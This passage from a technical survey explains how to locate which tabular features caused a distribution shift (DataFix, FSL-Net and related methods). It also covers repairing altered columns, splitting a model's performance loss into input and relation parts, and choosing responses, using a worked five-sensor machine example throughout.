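The number of features removed in each round depends on the estimated distance. Starting at the top of the ranking, the method removes features until their importances add up to at least τ times the distance. The importances of all the features sum to 1, and τ is a constant that the researchers chose on simulated data. Suppose there are 100 features, the distance is 0.6 and τ is 0.1, so the removed importances must add up to at least 0.06. If the top three features have importances of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, the method removes all three, since the first two add up to only 0.05. It never removes a feature whose importance is at or below the average, which is 0.01 in this example.

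Repetition matters because, while a badly damaged column is present, the forest can separate the datasets without using a slightly damaged one. The loop ends when the distance is 0.02 or less, when half the features are gone, or when a round removes nothing. A last step plots the distance against the number of removed features, finds the bend where further removals stop helping, and puts back the features removed after that point.

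The researchers tested DataFix on 12 datasets with between 8 and 198,473 features. They split each dataset in half and altered 5%, 10% or 25% of the columns in one half, in ten ways.

| No. | Change to the altered columns | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random numbers between 0 and 1 replace the values | marginal |
| 2 | x becomes 1 − x | usually marginal |
| 3 | Each column gets its own random order | correlation |
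| 4 | A small constant is added or subtracted at random | marginal |
| 5 | Values become 0 or 1 by rounding | marginal |
| 6 | Yes-or-no values flip with a fixed probability | usually marginal |
| 7 | A neural network transforms the values | marginal |
| 8 | All the columns get the same random order | locally preserved correlation |
| 9 | Predictions from similar records replace numerical values | depends on the data |
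| 10 | Predictions from similar records replace categories | depends on the data |

The paper's running text once gives number 6 as the second kind of shuffling, but its table correctly lists it as number 8.

Barrabés and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well each method found the altered features. DataFix did best overall, even against versions of the conditional tests that were given the number of altered features. Four feature-selection methods, which rank columns by how much they reveal about a record's origin, did well on marginal shifts but failed completely on numbers 3 and 8.

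A method that scores columns individually cannot avoid this failure, for the same reason that feature-wise tests miss correlation shifts. *MINERVA* (2025) proves a similar result for an outcome that depends on whether two of many independent columns are equal. Two of the four selection methods consider combinations, but they build them from columns already selected, and after a shuffle they have no selected columns to start from.

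Random forests also did poorly in the MINERVA experiment. For yes-or-no columns, equality is the parity relation from the earlier example. DataFix would therefore probably struggle to find a parity shift among many columns. The shuffled benchmark columns are easier because they are usually directly related to many other columns.

DataFix did less well on simulated correlation shifts with 1,000 features, of which 200 were altered. Its lowest score was for the locally preserved shift, dataset 8, but it scored similarly on datasets 5 and 7, where the altered features also lost their correlations with each other. The main difficulty may therefore be detecting lost correlations among so many features, rather than the altered group looking normal on its own. On datasets 7 and 8, the score statistic did better than DataFix when given the number of altered features, but did poorly without it.

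### FSL-Net: learning to localize

DataFix must train new forests for every pair of datasets, which took up to 13 hours on a table of 1,227 health-related traits. FSL-Net, which Barrabés and colleagues published in 2025, does nearly all of this work in a single training phase. Its neural network learns from examples to recognize altered features, then processes a new pair of datasets in one pass.

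The network first summarises each dataset with three sets of numbers per feature. The first set contains the single-column statistics mentioned earlier, such as the median. The other two come from small networks that process several neighbouring columns together and average the results over all records.

Even a simple average of this kind can capture dependence. For example, we can take the difference a − b in each record, replace negative values with zero, and average the results. This gives 0.18 in the reference data. If a and b lose their correlation but keep the same marginals, the average rises to 0.56.

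FSL-Net then squares the differences between the two datasets' summaries and rescales them. A final network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that each feature has shifted, and FSL-Net reports every feature with a probability above 0.5.

FSL-Net was trained on 1,350 datasets, with up to 25% of the columns altered in each example. The paper describes the test shifts as different from those in training, but the correlation shifts differ only slightly. The training shifts replaced values with random draws from the reference data, and the test shifts shuffled the existing values. Both produce the same distribution apart from chance variation. The results therefore show that FSL-Net can handle new datasets, but not that it can handle new kinds of correlation shift.

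On the DataFix benchmark, FSL-Net was about as accurate as DataFix and on average 36 times as fast. It processed the table of health-related traits in two minutes. It was weaker at finding two kinds of small change, numbers 4 and 9 in the table above.

The researchers also trained versions with only some of the summaries, for three days each.

| Summaries given to the final network | Mean F1 score |
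|---|---|
| Single-column statistics | 0.710 |
| Simple multi-column averages | 0.742 |
| Deep multi-column averages | 0.783 |
| Both multi-column averages | 0.770 |
| Single-column statistics and simple averages | 0.855 |
| Single-column statistics and deep averages | 0.878 |
| All three | 0.889 |

Single-column statistics reach 0.710 largely because most of the test shifts are marginal, so this score is weak evidence of how well they work on correlation shifts. Applying a fixed threshold to the same statistics, without the final network, gives only 0.307. Four more days of training raised the full model's score from 0.889 to 0.894.

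The design has a weakness in wide tables. The simple averages combine 75 neighbouring columns, and the deep ones cover a similarly limited stretch. If two columns are 500 places apart and only the link between them breaks, no summary changes. The benchmark doesn't reveal this problem, because shuffling a column breaks its links with all the others, including nearby ones. An analyst could run FSL-Net several times with the columns in different orders, but a particular pair would rarely end up close together in a table with thousands of columns.

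### Newer methods

Several recent methods look for something other than the smallest removable set. For each candidate set of features, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reweights the reference records so that those features have the same distribution as in deployment, then checks whether the rest of the data also match. The ideal weight is q(x_S)/p(x_S), where S is now the candidate set. This weight changes the distribution of S but not the distribution of the other features given S, so the full distributions match if and only if S is drift inducing in the sense of Hinder and colleagues.

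This works well when a hospital receives older patients whose other measurements differ in the usual way for their age, because reweighting by age is then enough. It is less informative about the slow data logger, where the pair {a, b} and the single sensor s each keep their own distribution. All the weights then equal 1, so reweighting by either changes nothing, and only the full set {a, b, s} passes.

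Springer and Laio start from the records their nearest-neighbour method has flagged as unusual. They give each feature a weight in the distance between records, and adjust the weights so that as many of the flagged records' neighbours as possible come from the same dataset. A penalty pushes most weights towards zero, and they attribute the shift to the features with the largest remaining weights.

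In one test, one of four clusters of records was moved along three of the 20 features. The method consistently identified those three features once the cluster had moved a moderate distance. Moving a cluster changes the marginals, so this test does not show how well the method would work on a correlation shift.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) assigns parts of a shift to groups of features. A probabilistic circuit builds a joint distribution from smaller distributions, each over a known group of variables. The squared distance between two datasets is a sum with one term for each selected part of the circuit, so an analyst can see which groups contribute most. When images of the digit 8 replaced images of 0, the largest contributions came from the centre of the image, where an 8 has an extra stroke. The groups can overlap, and the paper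 treats their contributions as clues to where a shift occurs, not as causal explanations.

If recent outcomes are available, an analyst can also ask which features now relate differently to the outcome. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for a small set of such features to explain why a model's performance has dropped.

### When the question has no answer

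The slow logger delays sensors a and b, but the definition attributes the shift to the machine's sensor s. This is because the readings look the same whether a and b are late or s is, and the definition uses the explanation with the fewest altered features. That is sensible if sensors fail independently, but one slow logger is a single fault even if it affects two sensors.

For Gaussian correlation shifts, the graph introduced earlier, which has a line between any two features whose correlation changed, shows when the definition gives the right answer. Removing a set of features restores the match if and only if every line has at least one end in that set. Such a set is called a *vertex cover*. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large graph, but fast methods exist for the bipartite graphs of locally preserved shifts.

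In a locally preserved shift, every line runs between an altered and an unaltered feature. The altered features are then the only smallest cover exactly when the following condition holds:

every group of altered features has changed links with a larger number of unaltered features.

If only sensor a is late, its links with two unaltered sensors, b and s, have changed, so the definition correctly picks a. If a and b are late together, their links have changed with only one unaltered sensor, s, so the condition fails. It would hold if the machine had three sensors like s, but with two there would be a tie.

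Barrabés and colleagues point out that nobody can trace this kind of shift to particular features if the altered and unaltered groups are the same size, because nothing shows which group moved. They therefore assume that more features are unaltered than altered. The machine meets that assumption, with three unaltered sensors and two altered ones, but the answer is still wrong because two of the unaltered sensors, t and u, have no links that could reveal which of the others are altered. Marginal shifts can be traced even when the groups are the same size. If two of four sensors read too high, their histograms show which two.

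The parity example also meets the assumption and has no unique answer, because removing any one of the three bits restores the match. Hinder and colleagues' definition gives a unique answer, but it consists of all three bits.

Another kind of tie occurs when readings from a arrive one hour late and those from b two hours late. All the links among a, b and s disappear, and removing any two of these sensors restores the match. The score statistic can't show which two are late. It is 22.5 for a and b and 0.37 for s, but it would have the same values if a and s had been late instead, because the readings would follow the same distribution. It is higher for a and b only because the link between them used to be the strongest.

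Adding the recorded outcomes as a sixth column can break such ties. If the logger for a and b is slow, a and b have also lost their links with the outcome, so the smallest removable sets are {a, b} and {s, outcome}. If the engineer knows that the outcomes are correct, only {a, b} remains. If s had been late instead, it would have lost its links with a, b and the outcome, and {s} would be the only smallest set.

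### Repairing the altered features

Before replacing values, an engineer has to find out whether they are wrong or the world has changed. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes tracing the features back through a map of the system to look for an internal cause, such as a parsing error. If the engineer finds none, they consider external causes, and sometimes the cause remains unknown.

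If the values are wrong, one repair is to predict them from the other features. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional mean, the average value of the altered feature among records with the same values of the other features. Barrabés and colleagues show that filling in conditional means creates a new shift, because it removes the scatter of real values around that average.

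On the machine, the conditional mean of a is 0.867b + 0.067s. Replacing a's readings with this mean reduces their variance from 1 to 0.81. It also makes a an exact function of b and s, so anyone who knew the formula could recognise every repaired record. The total variation distance from the reference data is therefore 1, even though the filled values are close to the true ones. If sensor t breaks, its conditional mean is always zero because the other sensors carry no information about it, so the repaired column looks like the output of a stuck sensor.

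DF-Correct, the repair part of DataFix, aims to match the reference distribution instead. It discards the altered values and makes three repaired versions of the data, filling the gaps with values from similar records, predictions from linear regression, or random draws from the reference data. For each version it trains a classifier to tell the repaired records from the reference records, and keeps the version with the smallest estimated distance. If that distance is below 0.1, the repair is finished.

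Otherwise, it selects the records that the classifier most clearly identifies as repaired, up to half of the total. For each, it tries many sets of replacement values, most of them from reference records, and keeps the set that makes the record look most like reference data. It then retrains the classifier and may repeat the process. Restricting the choice to these candidates matters because a free search could find strange values that mislead the classifier without making the data more realistic.

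Barrabés and colleagues tested whether the repaired data were useful for training by fitting models to them and measuring the models' performance on the reference data. The Musk2 task is to recognise musk molecules, scored by balanced accuracy (higher is better). The Energy task is to predict energy use, scored by error (lower is better). "Repaired only" means the model could use only the repaired columns.

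| Training data | Musk2 accuracy, repaired only | Musk2 accuracy, all columns | Energy error, repaired only | Energy error, all columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, before alteration | 0.951 | 0.964 | 0.093 | 0.082 |
| DF-Correct | 0.902 | 0.957 | 0.089 | 0.080 |
| Linear regression | 0.871 | 0.938 | 0.191 | 0.205 |
| Column average | 0.500 | 0.961 | 0.122 | 0.083 |

Models that used only DF-Correct's repaired columns did much better than those trained on column averages, so the repairs clearly preserve useful information. But when the unaltered columns were also available, the averages did about as well as the repairs. Replacing every value in a column with the average amounts to deleting the column, because a constant column gives a model no information. Deletion may therefore be enough when plenty of sound features remain, and it is much simpler.

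On the Energy data, DF-Correct even did slightly better than the original data. The method may have had an advantage because the researchers took many of the replacement values from the reference records they later used to test the models.

Matching the distribution is also the wrong goal if an existing model has to make predictions from the repaired records. For the model that adds a and b, replacing a with its conditional mean adds 0.19 to the mean squared error. Drawing a random value from the correct conditional distribution makes the distributions match exactly but adds 0.37, because the random scatter is unrelated to the true scatter. If the only fault is that a is one unit too high, subtracting one removes the error. DF-Correct can't do this because it discards the altered values before it starts.

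The greatest danger is repairing the wrong feature. If an engineer follows the definition when the logger for a and b is slow, DF-Correct will replace the correct readings of s with values that fit the hour-old readings of a and b. If it succeeds, the five columns match the reference data again and the alarm stops. But the model still adds two old readings, and its mean squared error remains 7.6 higher than before the fault.

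## When a shift harms the model

The size of a shift depends on neither the model nor the outcome, so it cannot show how much accuracy a model loses. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, give two reasons why a large shift in a feature may not matter. The model may barely use the feature, or the performance measure may be insensitive to the change. An analyst has to examine the model's errors to measure the harm.

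### Splitting the change in error

For feature values x, let R_p(x) be the model's average loss on reference records with those values, and R_q(x) its average loss on deployment records with the same values. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the change in average loss as

E_q[loss] − E_p[loss] = (E_q[R_p(X)] − E_p[R_p(X)]) + E_q[R_q(X) − R_p(X)],

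where E_p and E_q are averages over the reference and deployment distributions. The difference in brackets is the *input part*, the loss that new inputs would add if their relation to the outcome had not changed. The last term is the *relation part*, which arises because the same inputs now go with different outcomes.

We can calculate both parts for three models on the five-sensor machine. One adds a and b, one predicts s, and one uses only a, with a slope of 1.9.

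| Event | Model | Input part | Relation part | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling with s removed | a + b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow logger for a and b | a + b | 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Coupling with s removed | s | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Slow logger for a and b | s | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| a and b really lose their correlation, b recorded | 1.9a | 1.62 | 0 | 1.62 |
| The same, b not recorded | 1.9a | 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

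In the fourth row, the parts cancel. The 2 arises because the recorded combinations resemble ones for which s is a poor guide to a + b. The −2 arises because the recorded values of a and b are an hour old, and s still tracks the true values as well as it did before. A total of zero therefore does not rule out two large changes.

The last two rows describe the same event and the same model. Leaving out the column for b moves the whole loss into the relation part, so a large relation part may only mean that a column is missing.

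The split also depends on which inputs the analyst uses to compare the two relations. Suppose a clinic's model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. The share of older patients then rises from 20% to 50%, and the error rates rise to 7% and 30%. The overall error rate goes from 8% to 18.5%. The formula above gives an input part of 4.5 percentage points and a relation part of 6. If the analyst instead measures the change in relation on the old mix of patients, the relation part is 3.6 points.

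Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the relations on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

Cai and colleagues estimate the shared inputs with a classifier that tries to separate the two datasets, giving little weight to records that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct dataset. The change in loss then has three parts: moving from the reference inputs to the shared ones, changing the relation between inputs and outcome on the shared inputs, and moving from the shared inputs to the deployment ones. For the clinic, these are 1.8, 4.5 and 4.2 points. A large third part suggests that some deployment inputs were rare or absent in training. Cai and colleagues admit that the division between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary.

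### Which part dominates in practice

WhyShift, a 2023 collection of test cases, applied this method to tables of census and traffic data. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models in one place or period and tested them in another. They found 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of these, the relation part accounted for more than half of the fall, and in 70.2% for more than 60% of it. (The paper's introduction puts the share of pairs with a dominant relation part at 80%.)

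They examined seven pairs more closely.

| Prediction task | Training data → test data | Fall in accuracy, points | Relation part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trip over 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severity of a road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
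| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

The last pair is artificial. The researchers resampled Californians by age to shift the inputs, because nearly all the natural shifts came mainly from changes in the relation between inputs and outcome.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the cause, and the Puerto Rico case supports this. The largest differences were among college-educated people in jobs such as management, finance and law, where language skills matter. When the researchers added a column for English proficiency, accuracy fell by only 2.1 points instead of 10.3. Most of what looked like a changed relation was a change in an unrecorded feature, as in the last row of the machine's table. Adding the same column did not significantly improve a model moved from California to South Dakota.

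These figures come from five datasets and from pairs chosen because accuracy had fallen a lot, so they don't show how often an arbitrary shift is harmful. Liu and colleagues expect the relation between inputs and label to change less in images and text, since the pixels or words usually contain most of what determines the label.

### Finding the subgroups and features behind a decline

Average performance can hide a group for whom the model has become much worse, so the SHIFT framework of Singh and colleagues searches for such groups. The analyst first chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss of performance that matter. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a candidate group and the rest to test whether the group's loss exceeds the chosen limit. It tests the loss due to changes in the inputs separately from the loss due to changes in their relation to the outcome. If either test detects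 a loss above the limit, a second stage tests whether a change in only a few features could explain it.

Focusing on harm can change which features a test flags. In one simulation, two features shifted, but neither the model nor the outcome depended on one of them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the score statistic of Kulinski and colleagues flagged both features. SHIFT flagged only the one that affected accuracy.

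However, the second stage assumes that a proposed explanation is adequate and keeps it unless the data reject it. With few records, the test rejects few explanations, so a feature can stay on the list for lack of evidence against it.

In one case, researchers trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital unexpectedly. They used 7,468 records from an academic hospital, then applied the model to 6,515 records from a hospital that serves mainly disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT's leading explanation for both parts of the loss was the number of emergency-department visits. The researchers checked the data extraction and found that the two hospitals had computed this number differently. After they corrected it, the input part of the loss was no longer significant in any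 group.

In another case, a model of public insurance coverage lost 13.7 points of accuracy when it was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. SHIFT identified the demographic features and a group containing about half of the new records. Updating the model only for that group and those features raised its AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, while retraining it for everyone gave 0.730. The confidence intervals overlap, so the targeted update's advantage is tentative.

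SGShift, the method of Lyu and colleagues, deals only with the relation part and needs recent outcomes. It keeps the old model h and learns a correction on top of it:

g(E_q[Y | X]) = h(X) + δ_1x_1 + … + δ_dx_d.

The function g puts the outcome on a suitable scale, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the explanation. One version adds artificial copies of the features, called knockoffs, which depend on one another in the same way as the originals but have no link of their own to the outcome. The explanation then includes a real feature only if it is clearly more important than its copy.

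Lyu and colleagues applied SGShift to models that predict which COVID-19 patients are hospitalized. The reference data covered 11,268 patients diagnosed before 2022, and the deployment data covered 2,219 patients from January 2022, early in the Omicron wave. The share of patients hospitalized had fallen from 22.6% to 16.2%. For every type of model, SGShift ranked respiratory failure highest and gave it a negative correction, which means the old models overestimated how much it raised the risk of hospitalization. This agrees with clinical evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease than Delta.

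In tests on the same data where the shifted features were known, the knockoff version of SGShift separated shifted from unshifted features with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for an adapted method based on Shapley values. But the researchers created these shifts by perturbing the expected outcome on the scale of g, the form that SGShift assumes.

A correction can also include features that did not cause the shift. With the slow logger, the best prediction from the recorded readings is s. The correction to a + b is therefore −a − b + s, and SGShift would list s alongside the two faulty columns.

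### Measuring both shifts when the inputs barely overlap

Computing the split requires R_p at the deployment inputs, but the reference data contain no outcomes for inputs that appear only in deployment. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that an average change in relation over such inputs has no definite value.

They instead pair reference records with nearby deployment records by optimal transport. Their covariate shift S_cov is essentially the average distance between paired inputs, and their concept shift S_cpt is the average distance between the outcome distributions at those inputs. For absolute error, they prove that

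deployment error ≤ reference error + L × S_cov + S_cpt,

where L is the fastest rate at which the model's prediction can change as its inputs move.

They tested the bound on a competition task, predicting the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure. They trained a neural network on 60 enzyme families and applied it to 120 others. The estimated bound generally lay just above the actual error, and the concept shift between families was large. On a harder image task, the bound was looser but still rose and fell with the error.

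The bound is an upper limit on how much the error can rise. Suppose the true value of a rises by one unit. S_cov is then 1, and L is √2 for the model a + b, so their product adds 1.41 to the bound. S_cpt is also 1, because each record's partner has a higher a and therefore a higher outcome. The bound is therefore 2.41, but the error does not rise. The relation between features and outcome hasn't changed, so a positive S_cpt is not evidence of concept drift in the usual sense.

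### Estimating harm without outcomes

The methods so far need at least some recent outcomes. An engineer who has only the machine's readings can't reliably tell how much worse the model a + b has become. A slow logger and a removed coupling look identical in the readings, but the squared error rises by 7.6 in one case and not at all in the other. A method that uses only the readings must give the same estimate for both, so it will be wrong by at least 3.8 in one of them, however much data it has.

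*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that reference records with outcomes and deployment records without them do not restrict how features relate to the outcome in deployment. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a simple example in which the feature distribution stays the same but random errors corrupt the labels, so accuracy falls and the drop cannot be detected from the features.

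When the damage is large, a few outcomes can show whether a shift harms the model. If the noise variance is 1, an engineer could collect ten outcomes, each from a different hour, and suspect the logger when the average squared error exceeds 2.5. This rule would be wrong less than 1% of the time if the coupling is gone, and about 2% of the time if the logger is slow. Detecting small changes takes more outcomes. An analyst needs roughly 250 to estimate an error rate of about 20% to within 5 points.

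Without any outcomes, the analyst has to assume something about the shift. If P(Y | X) is fixed, the relation part is zero and reweighted reference records give the rest. *Sparse joint shift*, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, introduced, is less restrictive. It lets the label and a small set I of features change together, as long as the remaining features keep their distribution given those:

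q(x_rest | x_I, y) = p(x_rest | x_I, y).

Customers may start to leave a company more often in some states and less often in others, while leavers in each state look the same as before. For SEES to work in this case, the remaining features must also differ enough between labels to reveal how the mix of labels and states has changed. SEES searches for weights that depend only on the label and a few features and make the reference features match the deployment features. It then applies these weights to the known reference errors.

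In a simulation of a COVID-19 variant, the share of positive tests rose from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones. SEES estimated that accuracy fell by 16.7 points, close to the true 15.5. A method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3 points, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6. The next table gives the typical error of each estimate, in percentage points, for real shifts between US states (employment and income) and between years (insurance).

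| Method | Employment | Income | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES, continuous version | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| SEES, discrete version | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Assumes label shift | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Assumes covariate shift | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The assumption suits changes in the link between a feature and the outcome, but not shuffled columns. With the slow logger, the set I of features that may shift would have to contain three of the five features, a, b and s, because each now relates differently to the others. The method can't work when more than half of the features may shift.

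An *explanation shift* test checks whether a model now reaches its predictions differently, but doesn't estimate the model's error. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) calculate Shapley values for held-out reference records and for new records, then train a classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. An AUC near 0.5 suggests no change. The test can detect a change without any assumption about the outcome, but an analyst who treats that change as a sign of harm is assuming that the model performs worse when its explanations change.

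In one experiment, the correlation between two normally distributed features rose from 0 to 0.2, and the outcome was their product plus noise. With 50,000 records from each distribution, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the features did not detect the shift (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on the Shapley values did, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. Testing Shapley values also ignores shifts in features that the model doesn't use, which prevents some needless alarms.

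On the machine, monitoring explanations can miss a harmful shift. For the model a + b, unconditional Shapley values are the readings of a and b, with zero for the other sensors. If the logger delays a and b together, their joint distribution stays the same and so does the distribution of the explanations, but the squared error rises by 7.6. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not overcome the theoretical limits on detecting harm without outcomes, and offer it as a source of hints for engineers. It is best suited to the period that *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* describes, after new records arrive but before anyone acts on the predictions.

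### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the kind of shift, but also on whether it is a recording fault or a change in the world.

| What has happened | Response | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One column has an offset or a new unit | Reverse the change in that column | Knowledge of the fault |
| One column is stuck or full of noise | Drop it and refit on reference data | Other features that carry similar information |
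| Two intact groups of columns no longer match | Rejoin them by time or identifier | A reliable key |
| Familiar combinations have become more or less common | Keep an accurate model, or reweight and refit a flawed one | Reference records of every combination |
| Combinations are new | Abstain, and collect outcomes for them | A way to recognise new combinations |
| The relation itself has changed | Retrain, or add a missing feature | Recent outcomes |

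For the slow logger, the responses differ greatly in what they achieve.

| Response to the slow logger | Remaining rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 |
| Reweight the reference data and refit | 7.6 |
| Always predict the average | 3.8 |
| Retrain on recent records | 2.8 |
| Match the rows by time of measurement | 0 |

Reweighting the reference records doesn't help, because they still follow the old relation and any weights give a + b again. Retraining helps, but only because the model switches to s. After someone fixes the logger, the retrained model still won't use two accurate sensors. Matching the rows restores full accuracy, but each prediction comes an hour late until the logger works again.

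Reweighting is useful when the world has really changed and a flawed model handles the change badly. Suppose readings from b arrive too late for live predictions, so the model has to use a alone, and a and b really do stop being correlated. An analyst can weight each reference record by q(x)/p(x) and refit the model. In principle, this lowers the slope from 1.9 to the correct value of 1 and requires no new outcomes.

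Reweighting works only if the reference data contain plenty of the combinations that have become common. If the correlation was 0.4 and falls to zero, 100 weighted records carry about as much information as 71 unweighted ones. If it was 0.5 or more, the variance of the weights is infinite. At 0.9 or above, the result depends almost entirely on the few records in which a and b disagreed. In the real datasets that Lyu and colleagues studied, reweighting recovered at most 15% of the lost performance. They think small samples were probably one reason, but reweighting would also have failed if the relation had changed.

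When a combination never occurred, even an unlimited number of reference records doesn't help. In the parity example, p(x) is zero for every record with an odd number of ones, so the weight q(x)/p(x) is undefined for half of the deployment data. The other records all get the same weight, which leaves the fitted model unchanged. A rule that uses z and a rule that uses the XOR of x and y both predict the reference outcomes perfectly, but they disagree on every new combination. Only outcomes for those combinations, or outside knowledge, can show which rule is right.

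Until then, the model can abstain. In the friction example, where a linear model omits the term (a − b)², the extra error rises to 11.2 when a and b lose their correlation. If the model makes no prediction when the two readings differ by more than 1.15, it skips 42% of the records, and the extra error on the rest is about 0.19. The drawback is that if there were no friction, the skipped predictions would have been as good as the others. This rule also doesn't protect against a slow logger, because the delayed readings of a and b still agree.
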